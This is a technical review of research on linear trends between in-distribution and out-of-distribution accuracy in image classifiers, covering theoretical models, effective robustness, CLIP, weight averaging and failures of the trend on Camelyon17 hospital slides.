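In an early explanation from 2018, Recht and colleagues supposed that the old and new test sets mix easy and hard pictures in different proportions. For example, suppose every model gets the easy pictures right, and hard pictures make up 20% of the old set and 34% of the new one. A model that solves half the hard pictures scores 90% on the old set and 83% on the new one, while a model that solves 80% of them scores 96% and 93.2%. All such models lie on a line with slope 0.34/0.20 = 1.7, almost the slope of the CIFAR-10.1 line. Recht and colleagues meant this only to illustrate how a line can arise.

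In their ImageNet study a year later, the same researchers gave each picture a hardness, drawn from a normal distribution, and each model a skill. They assumed that a model with skill s classifies a picture of hardness h correctly with probability Φ(s − h). If hardness has mean m and variance v, the model's accuracy is Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v)). The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on both test sets, so plotting the new set's probit accuracy against the original's gives a straight line. Harder pictures in the new set lower the line's intercept, and a wider spread of hardness lowers its slope.

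Miller and colleagues object that nobody knows what "hardness" corresponds to in real images. They prefer to start from a description of the data, which they can alter to see when the linear trend disappears.

### The Gaussian model

Their model has four parts:

1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. The input x is a list of d numbers. It equals y·μ, where μ is a fixed vector, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The two classes therefore form round clouds centred on μ and −μ.
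3. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ. The number α scales the original signal and γ scales the noise. Δ is a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction, and β sets how far the centres move along it.
4. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

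On probit axes, the models therefore lie near a line with slope α/γ, and their possible deviation from it shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension.

The proof is short. The product y·(θ·x) is positive when the classifier is right, and it follows a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. ID accuracy is therefore Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). Putting in the shifted centre and the shifted noise gives

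Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

This equation is exact. Its last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. When the dimension d is large, two independent random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d, so the last term nearly vanishes. This step requires Δ to be independent of θ, which is the theorem's key assumption and holds for any classifier trained only on the original data.

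In their simulation, Miller and colleagues set d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the deviation from the line is 0.136 probit units. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy should therefore have about 87.5% OOD accuracy, with a range of 84.5% to 90.1%. Covering N classifiers at once changes the 2 inside the logarithm to 2N, which raises the bound to only 0.24 for 3,000 classifiers. Logistic and ridge regression, trained on 30 to 100 examples, followed the line, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which the theorem does not cover.

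The theorem's line has no intercept, since a classifier at 50% accuracy stays at 50%. The last term of the exact equation would produce an intercept if every classifier had the same nonzero cosine with Δ. A slightly negative cosine, for example, would lower every classifier's accuracy by the same number of probit units.

### What the model implies for a growing shift

Miller and colleagues stated the theorem for plot A, with many models and one shift. But the exact equation also describes a single classifier as α/γ falls, which is a version of plot B. The figures in the table are calculated from this equation without its small last term, not measured in experiments.

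| α/γ | Classifier with 95% ID accuracy | Classifier with 99% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| 0.6 | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.5% | 82.4% |
| 0.2 | 62.9% | 67.9% |
| 0 (limit) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Accuracy declines smoothly to chance as α/γ falls to zero. (The theorem requires α to be positive, so the last row is a limit.) Successive equal decreases in α/γ lower the weaker classifier's accuracy by 4.4, 6.8, 9.3, 11.6 and 12.9 points, so the curve steepens gradually, without a sudden collapse. When accuracy is plotted against noise instead, each equal increase in noise lowers it by less than the one before. With α fixed at 1, accuracy is 79.5% at twice the original noise, 70.8% at three times and 66.0% at four times.

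Increasing β instead has little effect. In the simulation μ has length 1, and a displacement of about 10 in a random direction would change a typical classifier's accuracy by only one probit unit. This is a very large shift by most measures of distance between distributions. It would also be as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it, taking a classifier from 95% to either 99.6% or 74%.

The smooth decline depends on α/γ changing smoothly. The theorem does not relate that ratio to a physical quantity such as an angle of rotation, so if a few more degrees removed most of the signal the classifier uses, accuracy would fall just as suddenly. The model also does not cover a deep network whose internal features stop responding beyond some level of noise.

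### When the shift depends on the models

Miller and colleagues broke the theorem's premises one at a time. They first chose Δ to target a particular classifier, pointing it exactly opposite to the weights with a length of only 0.03. A random Δ of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.003 along the weights, so the targeted Δ has roughly ten times the component despite being 33 times shorter. With the simulation's other settings unchanged, a targeted classifier with 95% ID accuracy drops to about 75% instead of 87.5%. The other classifiers lose less accuracy, and the linear trend breaks down.

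Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, are the practical counterpart. Miller and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist them that kept about 65% accuracy under attack, compared with between 0% and 10% for ordinary networks. The resistant networks had 91% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Accuracy on unaltered pictures does not predict these differences under attack.

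Most natural shifts are not adversarial, and some recent statistical work assumes this. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) uses a model by Jeong and Rothenhäusler in which one distribution is a random reweighting of the other, so that different parts of the data become more or less common by chance. The independence premise is closely related to this assumption. But chance alone would raise a fixed model's accuracy as often as it lowered it, so it does not explain why rebuilt test sets tend to be harder than the originals.

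The independence premise also fails when the training data carry information about Δ. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution whose centres had moved partly in the direction of Δ. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. Models trained with the same amount of extra data fell roughly on one line, although the theorem does not guarantee this. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which models trained on images alone and models trained on images with text form two separate lines on each of four shifted test sets.

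### When the noise changes shape

The theorem assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, both before and after the shift. If some directions are noisier than others before the shift, adding equal noise to all of them removes the linear trend. In Miller and colleagues' simulation of this case, 490 of 500 coordinates have a noise variance of 1/2 and the other ten have a variance of 1/200. The shift adds a variance of 1/8 to all of them.

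A classifier with 90% ID accuracy that uses only the ten quiet coordinates drops to 60% under this shift, because the variance there rises 26-fold and its probit value is divided by √26. A classifier with the same ID accuracy that uses only the noisy coordinates drops to 87%, because the variance there rises by a quarter. The simulated classifiers that did well under this shift had a strong ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small.

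Here the points in plot A no longer fall on a line, but the severity curves in plot B stay smooth. Each classifier's probit value is its original value divided by √(1 + k × added variance), where k is 200 for the quiet coordinates and 2 for the noisy ones, so both curves fall gradually but at very different rates.

To test this on real pictures, Miller and colleagues added two kinds of Gaussian noise, of similar magnitude, to the CIFAR-10 test set and evaluated the same collection of models on both. Isotropic noise, which changes every pixel value independently and by the same typical amount, gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 pictures gave 0.93. This is good evidence for the covariance explanation, because they derived the prediction from the theoretical model and then built the shift to test it. But the experiment covers only one dataset and one family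 of noise. They also concede that the theory does not explain in advance why fog gives a clean line on CIFAR-10 and isotropic noise does not.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) studies linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations. It relates their OOD AUC to a similarity score that accounts for the data's covariance. A straight line fits this relation with an R² of 0.98 when the score uses the total covariance. With the pooled covariance, the relation becomes S-shaped and R² falls to 0.83.

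### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra start from the tendency of image classifiers to fail on the same pictures, and make no assumption about the shape of the data. If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy made their errors independently, they would be both right or both wrong on 62% of pictures. For pairs of ImageNet models, this percentage is about 25 percentage points higher than independence implies.

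The main quantity is the dominance probability, the share of images that the weaker of two models gets right and the stronger gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. If it were zero for every pair, each model would correctly classify every image that any weaker model does.

Three such models might have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second solves 10% of the pictures that the first misses, and the third solves another 10%. On new data, the gaps between the models' accuracies are the shares of pictures that fall in these two slices. If both slices grow or shrink by about the same factor, the three points stay close to a line. If the first slice grows to 40% and the second vanishes, the new accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.

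The argument therefore needs a second condition, that the shift does not change the probability of such slices too much. For ImageNet-V2, nearly all the relevant probabilities were between 0.69 and 1.38 times their ImageNet values, to within a percentage point. The second condition is not enough by itself. Mania and Sra construct three models with independent errors under a shift of the same size, and the middle model is 16.3 points off the line. If the models had been perfectly ordered, it could have been at most 5.5 points off. With both conditions met to the degree seen on ImageNet, and a dominance probability of up to 5%, their numerical search found that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three models.

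The conditions also cast doubt on whether the probit scale is special. For the ImageNet models, a straight line on probit axes has an R² of 0.998, but two joined line segments on ordinary axes reach 0.997. Mania and Sra suggest the probit curve may fit so well because it happens to run close to the limits their conditions allow.

Their account doesn't give a value for the slope. Checking the second condition requires labelled data from the new source, and for CIFAR-10.1 the condition holds only with much looser constants, which give a weak guarantee. Their account also doesn't explain why models resemble each other, which could be because of shared training data, similar architectures or something else.

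The account puts almost no limit on the shape of a severity curve, because the second condition does not depend on pictures that all the models get right or all get wrong. Suppose that at some noise level, a third of all pictures go from being classified correctly by all the models to being misclassified by all of them. Every severity curve then drops sharply at that level, while the line in plot A moves down by 33 points and keeps its slope.

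### Regression in high dimensions

Separate theoretical work derives the trend for a simplified neural network. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. Inputs are Gaussian, the target is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the network predicts a number. The shift changes the covariance of the inputs but not the relation between input and target. The paper computes the squared error exactly in the limit where the input dimension, the number of examples and the width of the network all grow in proportion.

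Ordinary linear regression shows the mechanism. Let λ be the variance of the training inputs along some direction, and r the variance of the new inputs along it. The test error is proportional to the average of r/λ over all directions. The model learns little about directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, so a shift raises the error when the new inputs vary more along those directions. If half the directions have λ = 1.6 and half have λ = 0.4, swapping the two variances in the new data multiplies the error by 2.125. A shift halfway there, with r = 1 everywhere, multiplies it by 1.5625, which is midway between 1 and 2.125.

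This severity curve is a straight line in squared error. The general formula for the random-feature network also gives a straight line if the overall scale of the inputs stays constant, because every term in it is linear in r. Like the Gaussian result, this one is derived from a mathematical model, and neither includes an abrupt failure as the shift grows.

For plot A, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that OOD error is an exactly linear function of ID error across networks of different width, provided there are more random features than training examples and no regularization. The slope is at least 1 for "hard" shifts, which move variance towards directions that varied little in training, and at most 1 for "easy" ones. ImageNet models show the same pattern, with a slope above 1 on greyscale pictures and below 1 on a set of especially clear pictures.

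In this theory, wider networks lose less accuracy because their lower ID error puts them further along the line. This agrees with *CNS-Bench*, which found that larger image models lose less accuracy because they have higher ID accuracy.

Tripuraneni and colleagues find an exact line under a change of covariance, while Miller and colleagues find that such a change destroys the line. The results are compatible because they compare different sets of models. Tripuraneni and colleagues vary only the width, whereas the classifiers that fell off the line in Miller and colleagues' simulation differed in regularization. A plot can therefore show a clean trend because its models differ in few respects.

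In the theory, the trend becomes strongly curved when there are fewer features than examples. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves that the trend holds approximately with some regularization, but the guarantee weakens as the number of features approaches the number of examples. The proof that harder shifts raise the error also requires the noise in the training labels to be small. For linear classifiers, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative.

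Lee and colleagues also trained random-feature models, each on 1,000 real examples and with 3,000 to 49,000 features. ID and OOD error had no clear linear relation, especially on foggy pictures from Tiny ImageNet and on the Camelyon17 hospital slides. They attribute this to concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label, which the theory assumes does not occur. That explanation is plausible for slides from another hospital but less obvious for fog, which doesn't change a picture's label.

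## Effective robustness: doing better than the trend predicts

When OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy along a line, a method can improve OOD accuracy just by raising ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed two quantities that separate this gain from a gain in robustness.

Let β be the trend fitted to ordinary models, so that β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is its OOD accuracy above that expectation:

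ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Relative robustness is the plain gain in OOD accuracy from applying a method. If f is the original model and f′ the model after the method, then

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

### Having one without the other

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a line from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 that can serve as an example of β. They used the logit scale, on which an accuracy p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)):

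logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4896

The line predicts 68.8% OOD accuracy for a network with 80% ID accuracy. The three examples below each change a network that scores exactly that. The accuracies are invented, but the predictions come from the line.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted by the line | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 0 | – |
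| Better architecture | 85.0% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0 | +6.4 |
| Special training that lowers ID accuracy | 70.0% | 62.0% | 57.2% | +4.8 | −6.8 |
| Original network, guessing on half the pictures | 40.0% | 34.4% | 29.7% | +4.7 | −34.4 |

The better architecture gains 6.4 points under the shift but has no effective robustness. The special training has high effective robustness but produces a worse classifier on both test sets. Guessing on half the pictures halves both accuracies, while the accuracy predicted by the line falls by more than half because the line is curved on ordinary axes. (The table ignores the one guess in a thousand that is correct by chance.) Taori and colleagues therefore say a useful method should raise both ρ and τ. None of the models they tested had large values of both.

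Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny alterations designed to fool it, is a real example. One test uses short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to people, and counts a network as right only if it is right on the worst frame in the run. On one such set, adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of +6.7 points, meaning they lost less between the single frame and the worst frame than other networks with the same accuracy. But their average τ was −8.5 points, because ordinary networks still got more of the worst frames right.

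### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard networks, 86 that used a technique meant to add robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The conditions covered natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and video frames, 38 kinds of image corruption, and several adversarial attacks. On the logit scale, the standard models' accuracies fit a line with an r² of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet.

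Many of the techniques worked on the synthetic shifts they were designed for, but little of this benefit carried over to natural shifts in collected images. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as changed brightness or blur, predicted behaviour on natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did, but networks trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on rebuilt test sets.

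More training data was the main exception, and the effect was small and irregular on ImageNet-V2:

| Model | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt (several) | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million pictures from JFT, a Google collection | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | −0.23 |

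The EfficientNet's accuracy dropped 7.5 points, where the trend predicted 8.6. The amount of training data alone didn't explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on fewer of its classes, accuracy changed but effective robustness (ρ) did not. They suggest, without settling the question, that random subsets of ImageNet may imitate the growth of a dataset poorly, or that extra data may raise ρ only once a dataset is so large that ID accuracy has nearly levelled off.

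One exception to this pattern is on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An adversarially trained network without extra data reached a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7 there. The baseline β is also harder to fit on some test sets. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so networks weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues had to fit β in two pieces.

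### Why CLIP stood above the line

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a family of models trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls the outputs for a picture and its own caption together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose caption has the output closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task's own labelled examples.

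Standard ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while zero-shot CLIP loses about 6. The reason was unclear because CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible explanations: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

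They ruled out training set size based on the earlier experiments with subsets of a training set. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained a CLIP model on the pictures with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

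Fang and colleagues also ran an experiment with YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They took a network that had learned from these pictures without any text and trained it further on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, keeping only that name from each caption. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under the shifts. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

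Prompts and the contrastive loss didn't explain the gap either. Some of the more than one hundred prompt variations raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, as the guessing network in the table above does. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the distribution of the training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers assemble a varied training set without paying anyone to label it.

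The evidence against language as the cause of the robustness is good, because the comparison held the pictures fixed. The evidence that diversity is the cause is weaker, since Fang and colleagues did not vary diversity separately. Their models were also weak. The best one trained on ImageNet pictures with their original text reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 76% for OpenAI's largest CLIP model.

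Andreassen and colleagues tested a large network trained on JFT's labelled images, without language. They mapped JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand and did not train the network on ImageNet. Its effective robustness matched CLIP's, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. They took this as a sign that much of CLIP's advantage comes from zero-shot use itself, because training on ImageNet afterwards removes that advantage.

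### Pretraining does not always move the line

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network, which means they continue training it on labelled examples of their own task. Miller and colleagues conjecture that viewpoint explains why fine-tuned ImageNet networks leave the common line on camera traps but stay on it for satellite images. ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the camera-trap training set does, so pretraining may teach a network to tolerate angles that are missing from its later training. Satellite images are always taken from directly above, so this tolerance doesn't help with them. Nobody has confirmed the conjecture. Pretraining is not the only influence, because the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also shifted the camera-trap line.

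It would fit the Gaussian model, in which a classifier departs from the linear trend if its training data contain information about the direction of the shift.

For CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues could test networks without fine-tuning, because ImageNet includes the CIFAR-10 classes. They gave enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to ImageNet networks and allowed only the matching answers. Nothing in these networks' training favoured the old test set over the rebuilt one, and they formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new pictures being harder for current networks, though not for people, who do equally well on both sets. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary line, below the zero-shot ImageNet networks.

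### Effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness (ρ) after every pass through the fine-tuning data. For pretrained networks, ρ peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then declined, although ID and OOD accuracy were both still increasing. Networks starting from random weights had no significant ρ at any point. Bigger networks and bigger, more varied pretraining sets gave a higher peak. By the end of fine-tuning, ρ had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. This may be why several of the heavily pretrained networks in Taori and colleagues' collection lay on the trend line.

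A pretrained network makes unusual mistakes when its effective robustness peaks. The ordinary models all misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test pictures, but the best pretrained network got 237 of these right, about one in ten. Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend assumes that a stronger model rarely misses a picture that a weaker one gets right, which isn't true of networks with high effective robustness. After fine-tuning, the JFT network's mistakes resembled those of ordinary models again.

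Forgetting doesn't seem to explain why effective robustness disappears during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy, but its effective robustness still disappeared. Keeping the original output classes didn't help either. Fine-tuning on the hardest examples gave more effective robustness but lower final accuracy.

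The remaining explanation, which Miller and colleagues discuss, is that training on one source favours patterns that work better on that source than elsewhere. A network would then gradually replace general cues with cues specific to ImageNet. This is consistent with the timing, but the experiments don't identify the cues.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, recovered part of the loss with a simple procedure they call WiSE-FT. They keep a copy of the zero-shot model's weights θ₀, fine-tune to get new weights θ₁, and use

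θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

with α between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the two. The table gives their accuracies for a large CLIP model with α = 0.5. The last column isn't theirs. It is calculated from the ImageNet-V2 line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ρ on ImageNet-V2 |
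|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | −0.1 |
| Averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | +1.8 |

On ImageNet-V2, fine-tuning added 6.3 points of accuracy but removed all the effective robustness. On the other four shifts it lowered accuracy, including by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A. The averaged network was more accurate than the fine-tuned one everywhere, and more accurate than the zero-shot one on every shift. On ImageNet-V2 it regained somewhat less than a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness, and its in-distribution accuracy was ten points higher than the zero-shot model's.

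Averaging the weights works here because the fine-tuned network began at θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two sets of weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights gives a network no better than chance. The gain is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' output scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had wider margins between its top two scores on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model had wider margins on most shifted sets. Each model's scores therefore tend to determine the averaged prediction on the pictures that model handles better. They do not fully explain the gain when all layers are fine-tuned.

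They also found that ordinary fine-tuning can reduce robustness without a visible change in ID accuracy. Two networks fine-tuned with learning rates ten times apart had ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Among models trained from scratch on one source, ID accuracy had been a good guide to accuracy under shift.

Others have since used the method on language models for a different purpose. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, averaging weights from early and late in training keeps the early model's varied answers and the late model's accuracy.

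### The objection to a single ID test set

The ImageNet test set measures ID accuracy for models trained on ImageNet, but it is slightly out of distribution for CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the web. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this biases the comparison. The mismatch lowers CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so the trend line predicts a lower OOD accuracy, and an ordinary OOD accuracy then looks like a gain in robustness.

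A group of models can look more robust when the ID test set comes from another group's training distribution. One study compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. When ImageNet was the ID test, the YFCC models had higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy. The ordering mostly reversed when the ID test was held-out data from YFCC.

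Their correction uses both tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID sets, the expected OOD accuracy β(x, y) satisfies

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

so the line becomes a plane. They fitted it to models trained on either source and to models trained on mixtures of the two. Effective robustness is still the OOD accuracy minus the prediction. The values below are averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. LAION is another large collection of captioned web pictures, and OpenCLIP is an independent reproduction of CLIP.

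| Models | ρ with one ID test | ρ with two ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP models trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| CLIP models trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | +22.59 | +1.30 |
| LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet, weights averaged | +8.29 | +4.68 |

Zero-shot models lose almost all of their advantage in effective robustness when the trend is fitted to accuracy on two in-distribution (ID) tests instead of one. For models involving LAION, a single ID test explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, while the plane fitted to two ID tests explained 98%.

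A second predictor always improves a fit, and accuracy on a LAION test set partly reveals whether a model learned from LAION, so the plane could hide a real difference between the two groups. The OpenCLIP row is some protection against this, because Shi and colleagues did not use those models to fit the plane, and its average error on them was 2.6 points, down from 22.6. But OpenCLIP still exceeded the prediction by 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, so the correction does not remove every gap.

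They draw no firm conclusions about the averaged models, because it is unclear what the training distribution is for a network with edited weights. The method also requires knowing each model's training data, which excludes OpenAI's original CLIP.

Fang et al. and Shi et al. agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both attribute CLIP's high accuracy under shift to its training images. Fang et al. count the benefit of broad data as robustness, while Shi et al. count it as good in-distribution performance on a broader distribution.

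### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, mostly report raw accuracy. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on ImageNet-A, on pictures of objects with misleading words attached, and on generated pictures of animals. They searched for animal prompts whose pictures would cause errors, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day, and CLIP's accuracy fell to 38% on the animal pictures. SigLIP 2, a later family with a different loss and different data selection, did best in nearly every condition.

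CLIP models fine-tuned to resist adversarial alterations did worse than standard CLIP on natural tests, scoring 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on objects with misleading labels. Taori and colleagues found similarly weak transfer from synthetic to natural shifts in older models in 2020.

Jia and colleagues don't fit a trend, so their results can't show whether SigLIP 2 has effective robustness or is simply a better classifier. They also use pictures that people selected or generated because some classifier failed on them, so the shift is closer to an adversarial one than to a change of camera or hospital.

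Two other papers describe the same general weakness. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) summarizes benchmarks in which current models are fragile to image distortions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents and unusual viewpoints.

### More robust, or familiar with more?

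A model could beat the trend because it handles unfamiliar conditions better, or because its pretraining data already covered conditions like those in the "shifted" test. Shi and colleagues doubt whether their OOD sets are still OOD for models trained on web-scale data.

Their detailed results suggest that zero-shot models gain from a wider range of training pictures. With a single in-distribution test, the LAION models gained 1.4 points on ImageNet-V2, whose pictures resemble ImageNet's, but 8.7 on sketches and 9.5 on renditions. The YFCC models, trained on pictures from Flickr, gained only 1.9 on sketches. The web as a whole, where LAION's pictures come from, presumably contains far more drawings than Flickr does, and the gain is largest where the training data probably contained similar pictures. Zero-shot CLIP also scored below 30% on the satellite and camera-trap tasks in WILDS, for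 which the web has fewer captioned examples.

Weight averaging is harder to explain this way. Wortsman and colleagues found that, compared with plain fine-tuning, it improved accuracy under shift by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 on the camera traps, even though the zero-shot model was poor at both tasks. Both networks started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same data, so the gain did not come from extra data.

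Settling the matter would require testing models on a shift that is certainly absent from their pretraining data, which only the developer can check when that data is private. The test would preferably cover several magnitudes of the shift, because effective robustness is a distance from the line in plot A, measured at one fixed shift. For example, a model far above the line on sketches may still have a breaking point as noise increases.

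## Shifts on which the linear trend fails or reverses

Effective robustness is not meaningful on a shift where models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies don't follow a linear trend. The best-known example is Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals.

### A new hospital

The task is to decide whether a small square, or patch, of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. The ID test set has another 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides. The OOD test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a fourth hospital, which stains and photographs its tissue differently. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

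Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on these data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%.

Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the patches) made the spread much smaller but did not eliminate it.

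Another possibility is that patches from the same slide look alike, which makes the test set effectively smaller than it seems. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by making several altered copies of each of a few images. OOD accuracy varied much more when such copies filled the test set than when they filled the training set. Chance would move a score of 90% by about 0.2 points either way if the 85,054 patches were independent, but if a model tends to get a whole slide right or wrong, the test set is closer to ten independent examples, one per slide.

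The ID test also has a weakness, because its patches come from slides the models trained on. A score of 95% on it is poor evidence of how well a model will do on a new slide from the same hospital, let alone one from a different hospital.

Miller and colleagues also found that every artificial corruption, including the noise that changes the covariance of the images, gave a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but they did not explain why.

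### How better models can do worse

On Camelyon17, ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. It could also be misleading, if OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. Wenzel and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on many datasets and never saw such a falling line, though they did see rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines at low OOD accuracy and shapeless clouds. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that falling lines exist and that the usual experiments miss them.

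OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises only if there is a spurious feature. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it 75% of the time everywhere, and the background identifies it 90% of the time in the training data. One model classifies 20% of pictures by background and the rest by shape, so its ID accuracy is 78%. Another classifies 80% of pictures by background, so its ID accuracy is 87%. The table gives their calculated OOD accuracy as the background becomes less reliable.

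| How often the background is right in the new data | Model that mostly uses shape | Model that mostly uses background | Slope between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 87% | 1 |
| 80% | 76% | 79% | 0.33 |
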